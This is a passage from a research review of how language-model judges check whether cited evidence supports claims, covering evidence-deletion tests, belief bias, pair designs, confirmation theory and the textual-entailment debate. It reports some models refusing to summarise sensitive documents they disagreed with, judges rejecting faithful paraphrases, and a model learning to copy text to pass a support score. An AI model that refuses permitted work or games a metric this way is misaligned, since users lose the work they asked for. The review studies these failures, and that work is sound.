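A score of 100 means that none of the verifier's correct verdicts remained after its evidence was deleted, and 0 means that deleting the evidence did not change its accuracy. The table shows results on FEVER, with the last column calculated from the other two.

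| Verifier | Accuracy with the evidence | Immediate sensitivity | Original label still given after the first deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.24% | 54.91 | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.78% | 75.15 | 20.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.08% | 43.79 | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.18% | 10.75 | 85.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on removed evidence | 95.66% | 99.06 | 0.9% |

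The verifier with ordinary fine-tuning had the highest accuracy, but it kept most of its verdicts after the sentences it had cited for them were removed. Its citations are therefore weak evidence of why it reached those verdicts.

It is less certain how much of this is outside knowledge. FEVER's annotators recorded enough evidence to settle a claim, not every sentence that would, so other good evidence may have remained in the list, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. The fine-tuned verifier still kept about 89% of its starting accuracy after four rounds, which makes it less likely that leftover evidence explains all of the persistence. Leftover evidence could still be the explanation, though, because when a verifier cites the wrong sentence, the program deletes that sentence and leaves the good evidence in the list.

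Another possible explanation is that the verifier learned to answer only "supported" or "refuted", since the team excluded claims whose correct label was "not enough information" and the ordinary fine-tuning probably contained no examples of abstaining. Guessing between those two labels wouldn't by itself keep 85.8% of the labels right, but the wording of FEVER's altered claims can give clues.

### Training a verifier to give up its verdict

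The last verifier in the table was trained with Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), which shows the model each training claim in two forms. The first includes the full list of sentences, and the model should give the correct label and cite the evidence. The second leaves out the evidence, and the model should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. To avoid leaving evidence in the second form, the team had three other language models search for evidence sentences that the annotators had missed, and added those that most of the three agreed on.

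The new verifier was trained only on FEVER, but its immediate sensitivity was also above 92 on three other datasets, about science, climate and COVID-19. Its accuracy was similar to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the science and COVID-19 claims, but lower on the climate claims, at 74.86% compared with 84.45%. Some of that gap may come from correct answers that the ordinary verifier gave from memory, which a support test shouldn't reward. The new verifier may also abstain too readily. In training, the label "not enough information" was used only for documents with sentences missing, so the verifier could have learned to recognise such documents instead of checking for evidence.

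REAL also addresses only wrongful acceptance. It trains a model to withdraw a verdict when the evidence is missing, but not to accept a supported claim that conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on references that conflict with such knowledge, but haven't tried it.

Another safeguard requires no retraining. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a program changes a verdict of "supported" to "not enough information" unless the judge has marked at least one passage as supporting the claim, with a confidence of at least 0.6, and has reported that the evidence covers the claim. This catches "supported" verdicts for which the judge marks no evidence, but it misses those for which the judge marks an irrelevant sentence with high confidence, as the Llama model did for Queen, because the program relies on the judge's own marks. It also can't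 undo a wrongful rejection.

### Whether stronger judges have outgrown the problem

GPT-5's results suggest that the problem is fading. With random swaps, it lost at most 2.8 points, on NQ-Open, while GPT-4o lost 27.1 to 48.7 points depending on the question set. The corruption study in DREAM also suggests this, because FACT's judge kept accepting well-cited myths that it had probably learned were false. But that study was very small, and GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Three studies from October and November 2026 tested newer models on related tasks.

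*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) found judges that trusted the supplied material too much. The test used internet standards, which newer standards often replace. Each judge had to say whether an answer cited a standard that was no longer in force. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards and, in some conditions, a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the links from that record, so it sometimes listed a replaced standard as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected errors each judge caught.

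| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The list of replaced standards has been public for decades, so these models had probably seen many of the replacements in training. If so, they mostly followed the record over both the texts and what they had learned. But Shah and colleagues set up a conflict between two supplied sources, so the result is only indirect evidence about outside knowledge.

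Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of conflict in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, though with models that were answering questions rather than judging citations. They chose questions that five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, reliably got right, and gave the models a document that argued for a wrong answer. On most of the question sets, the models usually adopted the document's answer. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers more often than the other three. That is often the right behavior when someone wants a correct answer, but a citation judge with the same habit would wrongly reject citations that do support their claims.

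The strongest evidence that the problem persists comes from Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models believe in one version and conflicted with it in the other. They measured how much less often a model reported the conflicting version faithfully. When models wrote summaries, this gap was 7.2 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 26.1 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

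The team also had models choose one of three entailment labels for the same documents, which is close to what a citation judge does. Across 19 versions of open-weight models, the average gap was 13.2 points on facts and mathematics and 33.0 points on health misinformation, social bias and other sensitive subjects. It was 0.8 points on historical, political and other questions where the models had no firm belief. The larger gap on sensitive subjects may have more to do with safety training, which teaches models not to repeat harmful claims, than with knowledge, but either would count as a wrongful rejection on a benchmark.

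The open-weight models had at most 70 billion parameters, and some were intermediate training versions, so these averages don't describe the best current judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 32.3 points when writing summaries, but it refused to summarise 46.6% of the sensitive documents it disagreed with, and the team counted refusals as unfaithful. A refusal, unlike a wrong verdict, is easy to notice and exclude from a score.

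The strongest judges therefore seem to be wrongly rejecting plain factual statements less often, though sensitive subjects are a likely exception. There is less evidence on wrongful acceptance. Wrongful acceptance made up most of GPT-5's remaining errors on SciQ, and Deng and colleagues tested only small or older models. It is also the error judges have the most chances to make when checking cited answers, because most claims in those answers are true.

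Many published support scores also come from older judges, such as GPT-4o in CiteEval and in the study by Thakur and colleagues. Both teams compared the model's labels with people's, which gives some protection against large errors. But people have belief bias too, so a model and a person may agree that a passage supports a claim because both already treat the claim as true.

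## How far comparing two claims shuts out outside knowledge

A judge with outside knowledge that valproate harms unborn children will find both claims in the valproate pair more believable. Comparing the two scores cancels only part of this effect, so outside knowledge can still affect the result of a pair test meant to measure how the judge reads the passage. Probability theory implies that this knowledge shouldn't make a judge prefer the stronger claim, but it can easily make the two claims look equally good.

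### What outside knowledge can do to the order

One claim *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Suppose that the stronger claim entails the licensed one. Let e be the cited passage and k everything else the judge believes, and write P(x | e, k) for the probability of x given both. Whenever the licensed claim is true, the stronger claim is either true as well or false, so:

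P(licensed | e, k) = P(stronger | e, k) + P(licensed true, stronger false | e, k)

The last term is a probability and can't be negative. Therefore:

P(licensed | e, k) ≥ P(stronger | e, k)

This holds for any passage and any background beliefs. An expert, a beginner and someone with badly mistaken views should all find the licensed claim at least as probable as the other, as long as each person's own probabilities are consistent.

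A pair test is stricter because the licensed claim has to score strictly higher, so the last term must be above zero. If the judge answers in labels, the term must also be large enough to put the two claims on different sides of a cut-off. In the valproate pair, this term is the probability that the drug is associated with the disorders without causing them. Someone who has only the passage has to take that possibility seriously, but someone who also knows what medicines regulators have concluded can almost rule it out.

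The table shows three judges of the same pair, with invented probabilities.

| Judge | Licensed claim | Stronger claim | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the passage | 0.95 | 0.40 | Supported, unsupported |
| Knows that both claims are true | 0.99 | 0.99 | Both supported |
| Thinks that both claims are false | 0.02 | 0.01 | Both unsupported |

Any cut-off between 0.40 and 0.95 separates the claims in the top row, but no sensible cut-off does so in the other two rows, which both end in ties and therefore count as violations. The judges in those two rows disobeyed the instruction to use only the passage, but they may still understand the difference between "associated with" and "results in". Nearly all the failures under ForceBench's strength prompts were ties, so this argument doesn't establish what caused them.

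### Probability and support

The inequality is about how probable a claim is, so support has to follow it only if "support" means that the claim is probable given the passage. The encyclopedia entry *Confirmation Theory* calls this *absolute confirmation*. A judge may instead take "support" to mean that the passage makes the claim more probable than it was before, which philosophers call *incremental confirmation*.

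Suppose a judge thinks a treatment is probably associated with less pain (0.90) but probably doesn't cause the improvement (0.30). It then reads a passage about a large randomised trial, and its probabilities rise to 0.99 and 0.90. The association is still the more probable claim, but the passage raised its probability by only 0.09, and the causal claim's by 0.60. A judge that scored claims by how much the passage raised their probability would prefer the causal claim, which is the stronger one, without being inconsistent.

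If a passage instead establishes only the association, the probability of the association rises from 0.90 to 1, and that of the causal claim rises from 0.30 to 0.33. The association gains more in absolute terms, but both probabilities increase by the same factor, 1/0.90. A judge that compared these factors would score the two claims equally, even though it had read the passage correctly.

Philosophers have long argued over a related rule, the *special consequence condition*, under which evidence that confirms a claim also confirms whatever the claim entails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation calls the rule "far from sacrosanct".

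People may confuse the two senses in practice. In a well-known experiment, participants read about a politically active graduate named Linda and rate "bank teller and feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", though it cannot be. Psychologists call this error the *conjunction fallacy*. Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, suggest that people who make it are usually judging, correctly, which statement the description confirms more. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) varied probability and confirmation separately in four studies, and the results favoured this account. *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012) disputes it, citing three further experiments.

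The absolute sense seems right for citations, because a reader wants to know whether the passage is enough to justify the claim. But the question in ForceBench's ordinary prompt is only whether the passage "supports" the claim, which could mean either sense. Its strength prompts are clearer, since the question there is whether the passage licenses the wording. Walden and colleagues' definition, that a source gives "more reason to believe" a claim, is closer to the incremental sense.

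### Which of the printed pairs are entailments

The inequality also requires the stronger claim to entail the licensed one. Wang and colleagues don't require this when they build pairs, and most of the five examples they print don't meet it.

| Pair | Does the stronger claim entail the licensed one? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Valproate (relation) | Yes, on an ordinary reading | A drug that results in a risk is also associated with it. |
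| Plague (modality) | No | Men could have been more susceptible without leaving any evidence of it. |
| Levetiracetam (scope) | No | The trial could have been in adults, with no trial in children. |
| Casinos (temporal) | No | The number could have changed since 2019. |
| Ebola (numeric) | Yes, on a loose reading | 2.0 falls within "around 1.5 to 2.0", though "typically" may describe a spread of values. |

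In the levetiracetam pair, the entailment arguably runs the other way. Children with status epilepticus are patients with status epilepticus, so a finding in these children is also a finding in some patients. The claim about "patients" goes beyond the passage only if it is read as meaning patients in general. Most readers probably would read it that way, but a judge that takes it literally could reasonably call a tie.

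Knowledge of the present could reverse the order in the casino pair. Suppose a judge has seen recent figures and assigns a 97% probability to Atlantic City having nine casinos now, but only 90% to the passage's 2019 figure, because that count may be wrong. These probabilities are consistent, but the judge rates the stronger claim as more likely and so fails the pair.

Passing this pair doesn't prove that a judge ignored what it knew, because that knowledge could also help it pass. If one of the casinos had closed since 2019, a judge that knew this would mark down "currently nine" as false and rank the two claims correctly without noticing the date in the passage.

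Five examples are too few to establish how common real entailments are among all 229 pairs. A benchmark could guarantee entailment in every pair by including the licensed claim in the stronger one, for example "New Jersey had nine casinos in 2019 and still has nine today". The claims would be clumsier, but consistent beliefs could no longer make the stronger claim more probable than the licensed one.

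### Control runs

A violation can mean that the judge missed a difference in strength between the claims or that it used outside knowledge. Two extra runs would help distinguish these causes. Both are proposals for ForceBench, although McKenna and colleagues used similar checks when they tested early models on inference.

The simplest check is to rerun the claim with the evidence removed or replaced by an irrelevant passage. The table shows how three judges would label the claim that valproate "results in" the disorders.

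| Passage | Judge that reads correctly | Judge that is blind to strength | Judge that answers from knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Associated with" the disorders | Unsupported | Supported | Supported |
| "Results in" the disorders | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Only the year the drug went on sale | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Only the last row separates the judge that is blind to strength from the one that answers from knowledge. To detect a judge that rejects claims from knowledge, an evaluator can use the same run and also ask the judge, without showing it any passage, whether each claim is true. If the judge calls both claims false without the passage and rejects both with it, it probably relied on its prior beliefs.

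This run would miss a judge that combines the passage with outside knowledge. Such a judge might reject the claim when the passage gives only a sales date, but use outside knowledge to infer "results in" from "associated with". An evaluator could catch this by replacing the real names in the passage and both claims with invented ones. Valproate would become a made-up drug, and the casinos would be in a made-up state. If the judge scores the original pair equally but ranks the renamed pair correctly, outside knowledge about the real drug probably caused the tie.

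If the tie remains after renaming, the more likely cause is that the judge doesn't distinguish stronger claims from weaker ones. The judge might also have a habit of reading associations as causes, as people did with invented names in Gershman and Ullman's experiment. That habit is also a kind of background belief, but about how people use language rather than about the drug. Renaming can also make a passage harder to follow, so an evaluator should check that the judge still accepts claims the passage supports about the invented drug as often as before.

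### Keeping the claim and changing the evidence

A pair can also consist of one claim and two passages, only one of which supports it. Bayes' theorem shows why this design deals better with outside knowledge. For a claim c and a passage e:

odds(c | e) = odds(c) × P(e | c) / P(e | not c)

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first factor on the right is the judge's odds before reading the passage, and the rest measures how strongly the passage counts for or against the claim. When an evaluator compares the results for one claim with two different passages, the first factor is the same in both and cancels. In a ForceBench pair, the two claims start with different odds, which don't cancel.

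Labels can hide the benefit here too. Suppose the judge starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a claim, and one passage multiplies those odds by 10 while the other divides them by 10. The final probabilities are 0.999 and 0.91. They are in the right order, but the judge may well label both "supported". Outside knowledge can also affect the second factor, for instance when a judge distrusts a passage and gives it no weight.

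In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) built a large dataset of this kind, VitaminC, from edits to Wikipedia. Annotators looked through about 305,000 edited sentences and found that 35% of the edits changed a fact. They then wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other doesn't. For example, one edit raised the figure for worldwide sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The older sentence supports the claim that Prius sold fewer than 5 million units, and the newer one refutes it.

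The team wanted models to use the evidence provided instead of what they had learned in training. They also wanted to remove clues in the wording of claims, which had let some models do surprisingly well on FEVER without being given any evidence. A clue in the claim can't help here, because the right answer changes even though the claim is the same in both cases.

A small model trained on FEVER changed its verdict on only 56% of FEVER claims when the evidence was edited to call for a different verdict. Adding VitaminC to its training data raised this to 86%. The 44% it missed at first can't all be attributed to memory, since the model may have failed to detect some of the edits.

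### Tampered tables and figures

*SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to scientific papers. Its claims are real sentences about a table or figure, taken from 180 papers, and annotators checked that the evidence supported each one. The annotators then altered the evidence so that it no longer supported the claim, for example by changing a number in a table, swapping the labels in a chart's legend or flipping a graph. They left the sentences unchanged because edited claims often contain words, such as "not", that reveal the edit.

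The main measure is *pair accuracy*:

pair accuracy = (pairs with both versions judged correctly) / (all pairs)

Random guessing gives a pair accuracy of 25%. A judge that ignores the evidence and gives each claim the same verdict both times scores 0%, regardless of its outside knowledge. In the team's first tests, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 79.1 on macro-F1, which grades each version separately, but its pair accuracy was only 60.6%.

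Fourteen teams competed on the dataset. Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* that the best systems reached a pair accuracy of 98.1%, but the six top-ranked systems all used the pairing. They typically found the two versions of the evidence for a claim and gave them opposite labels. The best system that judged each version alone reached 73.8%. The organisers call the ability to use the pairing a shortcoming of their design, because a real reviewer has only one version of a table. ForceBench avoids this problem by showing judges one claim at a time.

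The results also show that a model can often tell which version of a claim is right even when it gives both the same label. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the two top systems. On the development data, Claude Fable 5 had a pair accuracy of 74.4% when it judged each version alone, but picked the right version 97.7% of the time when it saw both. An earlier combination of three models gave both versions the same label in 96 of 352 pairs, and the published totals imply that it reversed the order in only three. Comparing the models' underlying scores instead of their labels fixed 80 of the pairs, while moving the cut-off gained at most half a percentage point.

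By Bayes' theorem, strong prior beliefs could produce this pattern by pushing both versions to the same side of the cut-off. But the difficulty of judging many of the claims from a single chart could alone produce ties. The combination accepted both versions in 65 of the 96 tied pairs and rejected both in 31. Some of the 65 may have occurred because models had learned the papers' findings in training, but nobody tested for this.

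In one experiment, Bao and colleagues gave the models extra text from the source paper, and accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.3%. The text described the original table or figure, so it made the claim look right even when the altered evidence didn't support it. Findings that a judge remembers could mislead it in the same way, though the models in this experiment were given the outside information.

Bao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to swapped labels that leave no visible trace of tampering. They seem to confuse support with truth. If an altered legend gives the highest line to a different method, the chart as shown contradicts the claim about which method did best, and a careful reader can see that without suspecting that anyone altered it. However, some of the edits were faulty. One made a result more statistically significant, which left the claim just as well supported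 as before, and the organisers agreed to remove the clearest cases of this kind.

When a judge sees both versions together, their order can also affect its choice. When Bao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to choose, it was right 97% of the time if the supporting version came first and 82% if that version came second. Anyone who shows a judge two claims together should therefore try both orders.

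### What each design can detect

The two designs catch different faults.

| Fault in the judge | One passage, two claims (ForceBench) | One claim, two passages (VitaminC, SciClaimEval) |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the passage and answers from knowledge. | It can pass if it believes the licensed claim and not the stronger one. | It fails every pair. |
| It overlooks overstatement. | It fails. | It can pass, because most edits change a fact and not the strength of the evidence. |
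| It relies on clues in the claim's wording. | It can pass. | It fails, because the wording doesn't change. |
| It relies on signs that someone edited the evidence. | It gains nothing, because the passage doesn't change. | It can pass. |

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) found that skill at checking altered claims doesn't necessarily carry over to checking claims against altered evidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on claims whose numbers they had altered while keeping the evidence fixed. It then classified 97.5% of such claims correctly, but its pair accuracy on 5,227 VitaminC pairs that differed only in a number in the evidence fell from 84.3% before training to 54.5%. The model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it treated "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million".

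Training on VitaminC instead raised pair accuracy to 96.6%, but the model got only 80.9% of the altered claims right. A model trained on both kinds of data got 97.2% on the pairs and 98.2% on the altered claims. These results come from single runs of a small model, and they concern numbers that are right or wrong, not claims that are slightly too strong. Larger models may transfer the skill better, but a developer who trains a judge on ForceBench-style pairs should also test it on pairs in which the evidence changes.

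## How much knowledge a reader needs to say what a passage supports

No judge can literally follow the instruction to use only the passage, because reading it requires knowing what the words mean and usually something about the things they refer to. *Turing's Dream and the Knowledge Challenge* describes a driver, John, who comes up behind a truck carrying concrete sewer pipes and sees a man on the load cutting the straps. Readers easily understand the continuation "John braked hard and swerved onto the shoulder" because they already know that loose pipes roll off trucks, which the story never mentions.

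If judges need some outside knowledge to say what a passage supports, and nobody can say exactly how much, checking a claim against the passage may be harder to separate from checking it against the world than tests of support assume. This problem affects every such test, including pair tests.

### The textual entailment debate

In 2005 and 2006, researchers argued about how much knowledge a reader needs to say what a passage supports, over a competition called Recognising Textual Entailment. Programs received a short text T and a hypothesis H and had to decide whether T entailed H. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, by the organisers Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), counts T as entailing H if an ordinary person who read T would normally conclude that H was "most likely true". This is looser than strict logical entailment. *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*,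 by Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues, calls the definition a little vague. It allows whatever knowledge an ordinary reader brings to the text, and "most likely" leaves room for doubt.

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, welcomed the competition but wanted the organisers to define which inferences the task covers. They described three kinds of inference that depend on what an author has committed to in writing, and a less clearly defined fourth kind that depends on knowledge of the world. The table gives an example of each. The last row combines two of their examples.

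| Kind | Text | Inference | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night" | He was in Baghdad on Sunday night. | The meaning of "arrived" |
| Conventional implicature | "Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians, could face the death penalty" | Hanssen sold FBI secrets to the Russians. | The author presents it as settled background. |
| Conversational implicature | "Some soldiers were killed" | Not all the soldiers were killed. | A helpful author would have written "all" if it were true. |
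| World knowledge | "Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night" | He was in Iraq on Sunday night. | Baghdad is in Iraq. |

An author can take back a conversational implicature without contradiction, for example by adding "in fact, we fear that all of them are dead". Small differences in wording also matter. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to the claim about Ames, but "According to the press, Ames was a successful spy" doesn't.

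Zaenen and colleagues would allow world knowledge, but they wanted an explicit account of which facts a program could use, because the organisers' labels seemed inconsistent. They doubted that anyone could say whether "Tuesday follows Monday" is a fact about language or about the world, and they thought it pointless to exclude well-known, stable facts such as the location of Baghdad. One text mentioned cows with "BSE – the so-called mad cow disease", and the organisers accepted the hypothesis that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is another name for mad cow disease, although a reader has to know what BSE stands for, which can also be the Bombay Stock Exchange. Another text mentioned the "Teen Spirit" coda of Kurt Cobain, the leader of Nirvana. The organisers rejected the hypothesis that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a Nirvana song, although a reader needs to know only that "Teen Spirit" is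 short for the song's title.

Some of the accepted inferences were too strong. For example, the organisers accepted the inference that a hippopotamus attacks a human from a sentence that hippos often "come into conflict with people". An expert on hippos might know that such conflicts are always attacks, but conflicts in general do not have to be.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, replied in a 2006 manuscript also called *Local Textual Inference*, with the subtitle "It's hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it". In one of his examples, a search for the claim that mobile phones may affect male fertility should find a document reporting that they can reduce a man's sperm count, even if the document does not state the biological link between sperm count and fertility. In *Robust Textual Inference*, a talk from the same year, Manning described the task as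 drawing conclusions "as a human would", with any common sense that this requires.

Crouch, Karttunen and Zaenen answered with a note titled *Circumscribing Is Not Excluding*. As the title suggests, a test can include inferences that need world knowledge and still mark them as such.

Manning seems to be right about ordinary cases. The annotators whom Rashkin and colleagues trained usually agreed about support without a list of permitted facts. But a typical reader's inferences are too loose a standard for testing whether a claim is stronger than its evidence. *Natural Language Inference* (MacCartney, 2009), a dissertation that Manning supervised, pairs the text "Several airlines polled saw costs grow more than expected" with the hypothesis that some of the companies in the poll "reported cost increases". MacCartney counts this inference as valid because an ordinary person would probably accept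 it, but notes that the airlines might not have disclosed their costs. A judge of citations should be stricter, since an answer that cites this text for what airlines reported adds a claim that the text doesn't contain. People who read "associated with" as "causes" make the same kind of inference.

### The running time of a trilogy

Rashkin and colleagues include an invented example in which the missing knowledge is much less controversial. The passage gives the running times of three films: 178 minutes for the theatrical edition of *The Fellowship of the Ring*, 179 for *The Two Towers* and 201 for *The Return of the King*. The claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes.

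178 + 179 + 201 = 558

The sum is correct, but the passage doesn't state that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues point out that this is background knowledge, which varies from person to person. The reader also has to assume that all three figures are for theatrical editions, because the passage specifies this only for the first film. Rashkin and colleagues list the example among the hard cases and don't give a verdict.

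If a judge knows which films belong to the trilogy, accepting the claim seems reasonable, because the judge still relies on the passage for the running times. If someone changed the first figure in the passage to 188, a judge who used outside knowledge only to identify the films would accept a total of 568 minutes and reject 558. A judge who remembered the real total would wrongly keep accepting 558.

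### Which knowledge to allow

The organisers of later entailment competitions added a condition meant to keep knowledge from replacing the text. According to *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, the text and background knowledge together must entail the hypothesis, but knowledge alone must not. For a cited passage e, background knowledge k and a claim c:

e and k together entail c, and k alone does not entail c

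This works for the films, since nobody can derive 558 minutes from a list of titles. As a general rule for citations, however, it is too strict, because a page that names Canberra as the capital of Australia would not entail that claim for readers who already know it. It is also too loose, because k could include the belief that anything associated with a disorder in a medical study is its cause. That belief alone doesn't entail that valproate causes anything, but together with the ForceBench passage it does. If k were the statement "if e is true, then c is true", any passage would support any claim.

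A better rule might let a judge use knowledge needed to understand the passage (*interpretive* knowledge) but not knowledge that gives an independent reason to believe the claim (*evidential* knowledge). Under this rule, a judge could use the meaning of "neurodevelopmental" when reading the valproate passage, but not the conclusions of medicines regulators, which make "results in" believable even without the passage.

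The rule needs two amendments. First, it should allow knowledge needed to understand either the passage or the claim. Someone can understand a passage about three films without knowing that they form a trilogy, but needs that fact to understand what the claim refers to. Second, the rule should exclude general beliefs, such as the belief that associations are usually causal. This belief is neither interpretive nor evidential as defined above, because a reader doesn't need it to understand "associated with", and by itself it gives almost no reason to believe anything about valproate. A support test should exclude it because it supplies a step in the argument that the passage leaves out. The safer version of the rule is that a judge may use only what is needed to understand the two texts.

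### Where the line blurs

Even this version leaves hard cases, because it is unclear how little a reader can know and still understand a passage. *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?* (2018) discusses the step from "a river floods" to "a river overflows its banks". The overflow could be part of what "flood" means, or a fact about how rivers flood. Place names raise a similar problem. Zaenen and colleagues would let a reader use the fact that Baghdad is in Iraq, whereas Walden and colleagues told their annotators not to assume that London is in England. Both instructions are workable, but annotators following them would give opposite labels to the same kind of claim.

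The BSE example is even harder because the same fact helps a reader interpret the passage and serves as evidence for the claim. To understand the passage, a reader needs to know that "BSE" stands for bovine spongiform encephalopathy. But someone who knows this probably also knows that the disease is mad cow disease, which is the claim being tested.

When a passage uses technical terms, what counts as supported depends on what the reader knows. The Ebola passage in ForceBench gives an R0 of around 1.5 to 2.0. An epidemiologist would accept it as support for the claim that one infected person typically infects one or two others when nobody is immune, since that is roughly what R0 means. A reader who has never seen the term can't tell whether the passage supports that claim. The epidemiologist might also accept that an outbreak would grow if nothing stopped it, because they know that is what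 an R0 above 1 means. For someone who has just looked up the definition, that is a short further inference.

It can also be unclear how much legal knowledge an inference requires. One text in the entailment competition reported that female employees were suing Wal-Mart, claiming that it had kept them out of management jobs because they were women. The hypothesis was that Wal-Mart "is sued for sexual discrimination". Zaenen and colleagues objected that this inference takes specialised legal knowledge. Many readers would say it takes only ordinary English, though a lawyer might want to know which law the employees had sued under.

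A complete list of permitted facts would be very long. *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (LoBue and Yates, 2011) identifies 20 common categories of common-sense knowledge in textual entailment examples, and each category can contain any number of facts.

An evaluator has three simpler options. One is to leave out the hard cases, as ForceBench's assistants did when they rejected pairs they couldn't judge without outside knowledge. This makes the labels more reliable, but it may remove many of the technical passages that cited answers depend on. Another is to name the intended reader, such as a practising doctor for a test of clinical answers, and recruit annotators who match. A third is to add the missing fact to the evidence. If the passage includes the sentence "These three films make up the trilogy", a judge doesn't need to know that already, and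 annotators can't disagree about whether to assume it. But the test then measures whether the passage and the added sentence together support the claim, and a reader who follows the citation won't find the added sentence there.

### The cost of too much strictness

A cautious evaluator might reject anything the passage doesn't state almost word for word. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report in *SEVA* what can happen when a judge tends to do this. SEVA is a small language model trained to match parts of a claim with parts of a source. When it rejects a claim, it also names one of six kinds of error and suggests a correction.

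In one case, the claim was that a policy "was implemented to reduce emissions". The source read, "The new regulation was enacted with the goal of lowering greenhouse gas output." The benchmark's answer key labels the claim attributable. SEVA rejected it for "scope inflation", on the grounds that "emissions" is broader than "greenhouse gas output", and suggested using the source's phrase instead.

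A broader word doesn't necessarily make a claim stronger. Zaenen and colleagues explain that a simple positive sentence stays true when a general term replaces a specific one. If Bill murdered John, then Bill killed John. Negation reverses the direction of the inference, so "Bill didn't murder John" doesn't imply "Bill didn't kill John". A policy meant to lower greenhouse gas output is therefore meant to reduce emissions of some kind, which is how most people would read the claim. SEVA's objection would hold only if "emissions" meant total pollutants, because a policy could lower one and raise another. In ForceBench's levetiracetam pair, by contrast, changing "children" to "patients" does strengthen the claim on its usual reading. A judge has to consider the whole sentence to tell these cases apart.

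SEVA rejected 35.9% of the attributable claims in ClearFacts, a 1,590-item benchmark. A final stage of training had raised that share from 31.8%, while cutting the share of bad claims it accepted from 38.5% to 25.4%. The paper doesn't report how many of the wrongful rejections involved paraphrases. Yuan and colleagues blame the training reward, which gave the model more ways to earn credit for describing an error than for accepting a claim, but they haven't tested a corrected reward. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current judges.

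The same model could also be too lenient. Given a source reporting that a treatment cut death rates by "approximately one-third", it accepted the claim that the drug reduced mortality "by 30%", on the grounds that the two figures are equivalent. Yuan and colleagues present this as a good result. But one third is about 33%, and the claim also drops "approximately", which counts as an overstatement on ForceBench's numeric axis. So making a judge stricter overall won't necessarily make it stricter about the claims it should reject.

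When a paraphrase is wrongly rejected, a developer who follows SEVA's advice will rewrite a sentence that was already fine. A model trained on such verdicts would learn that copying is the safest way to pass. The model that Pham and colleagues trained on a support score already copied most of its text. Readers would then get less of the plain-language explanation they may have wanted from an AI system.

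### Naming the kind of support

*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes labelling how a source supports a claim, rather than looking for one perfect boundary between supported and unsupported claims. Its candidate labels include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on extra assumptions. For example, if the source reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the question is what the cat sat on, the answer "a mat" is a quotation. The claim that the cat can sit is a deduction, and the claim that an animal sat on the mat depends on the assumption that a cat is an animal.

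Four commercial systems were given a fictional company's report, which listed "total revenue" as $847.2 million, and asked for the company's quarterly revenue. One system repeated the figure, one quoted it with the words around it, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote that "revenue" was $847.2 million, which assumes that the user meant total revenue. A yes-or-no test would pass all four answers, but a reader who planned to use the number might want to check the fourth more carefully.

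Under this scheme, the claim about the trilogy would be a deduction with an assumption, and an interface could display the assumption that these three films make up the trilogy. Readers who don't already know this could check it. This seems more useful than either verdict, since it shows readers what they would have to believe for the passage to support the claim.

The scheme is only a proposal, and it doesn't settle which assumptions are acceptable. The claim that valproate "results in" disorders could also carry the label "supported, assuming that the association is causal". That would be honest if the interface displayed the assumption, but a benchmark that counted every such label as a pass would reward overstatement. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference can be described as needing a tacit premise, so this category could grow quickly. They want the smallest set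 of labels that annotators can tell apart and readers can use.

Earlier work suggests that detailed labelling is slow. Przepiórkowski and colleagues set out to break 411 inferences from the third entailment competition into single steps. By their first report, they had finished just over 120 inferences and recorded almost 800 steps, more than six per inference. They marked steps as strong or defeasible (open to withdrawal), and needed a third category, "wishful thinking fallacies", for steps too weak to count even as defeasible, although the competition had given all of these inferences a plain "yes". A few broad labels would take less work and still separate quotations from inferences that depend on an unstated premise.

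### Why support is still not truth

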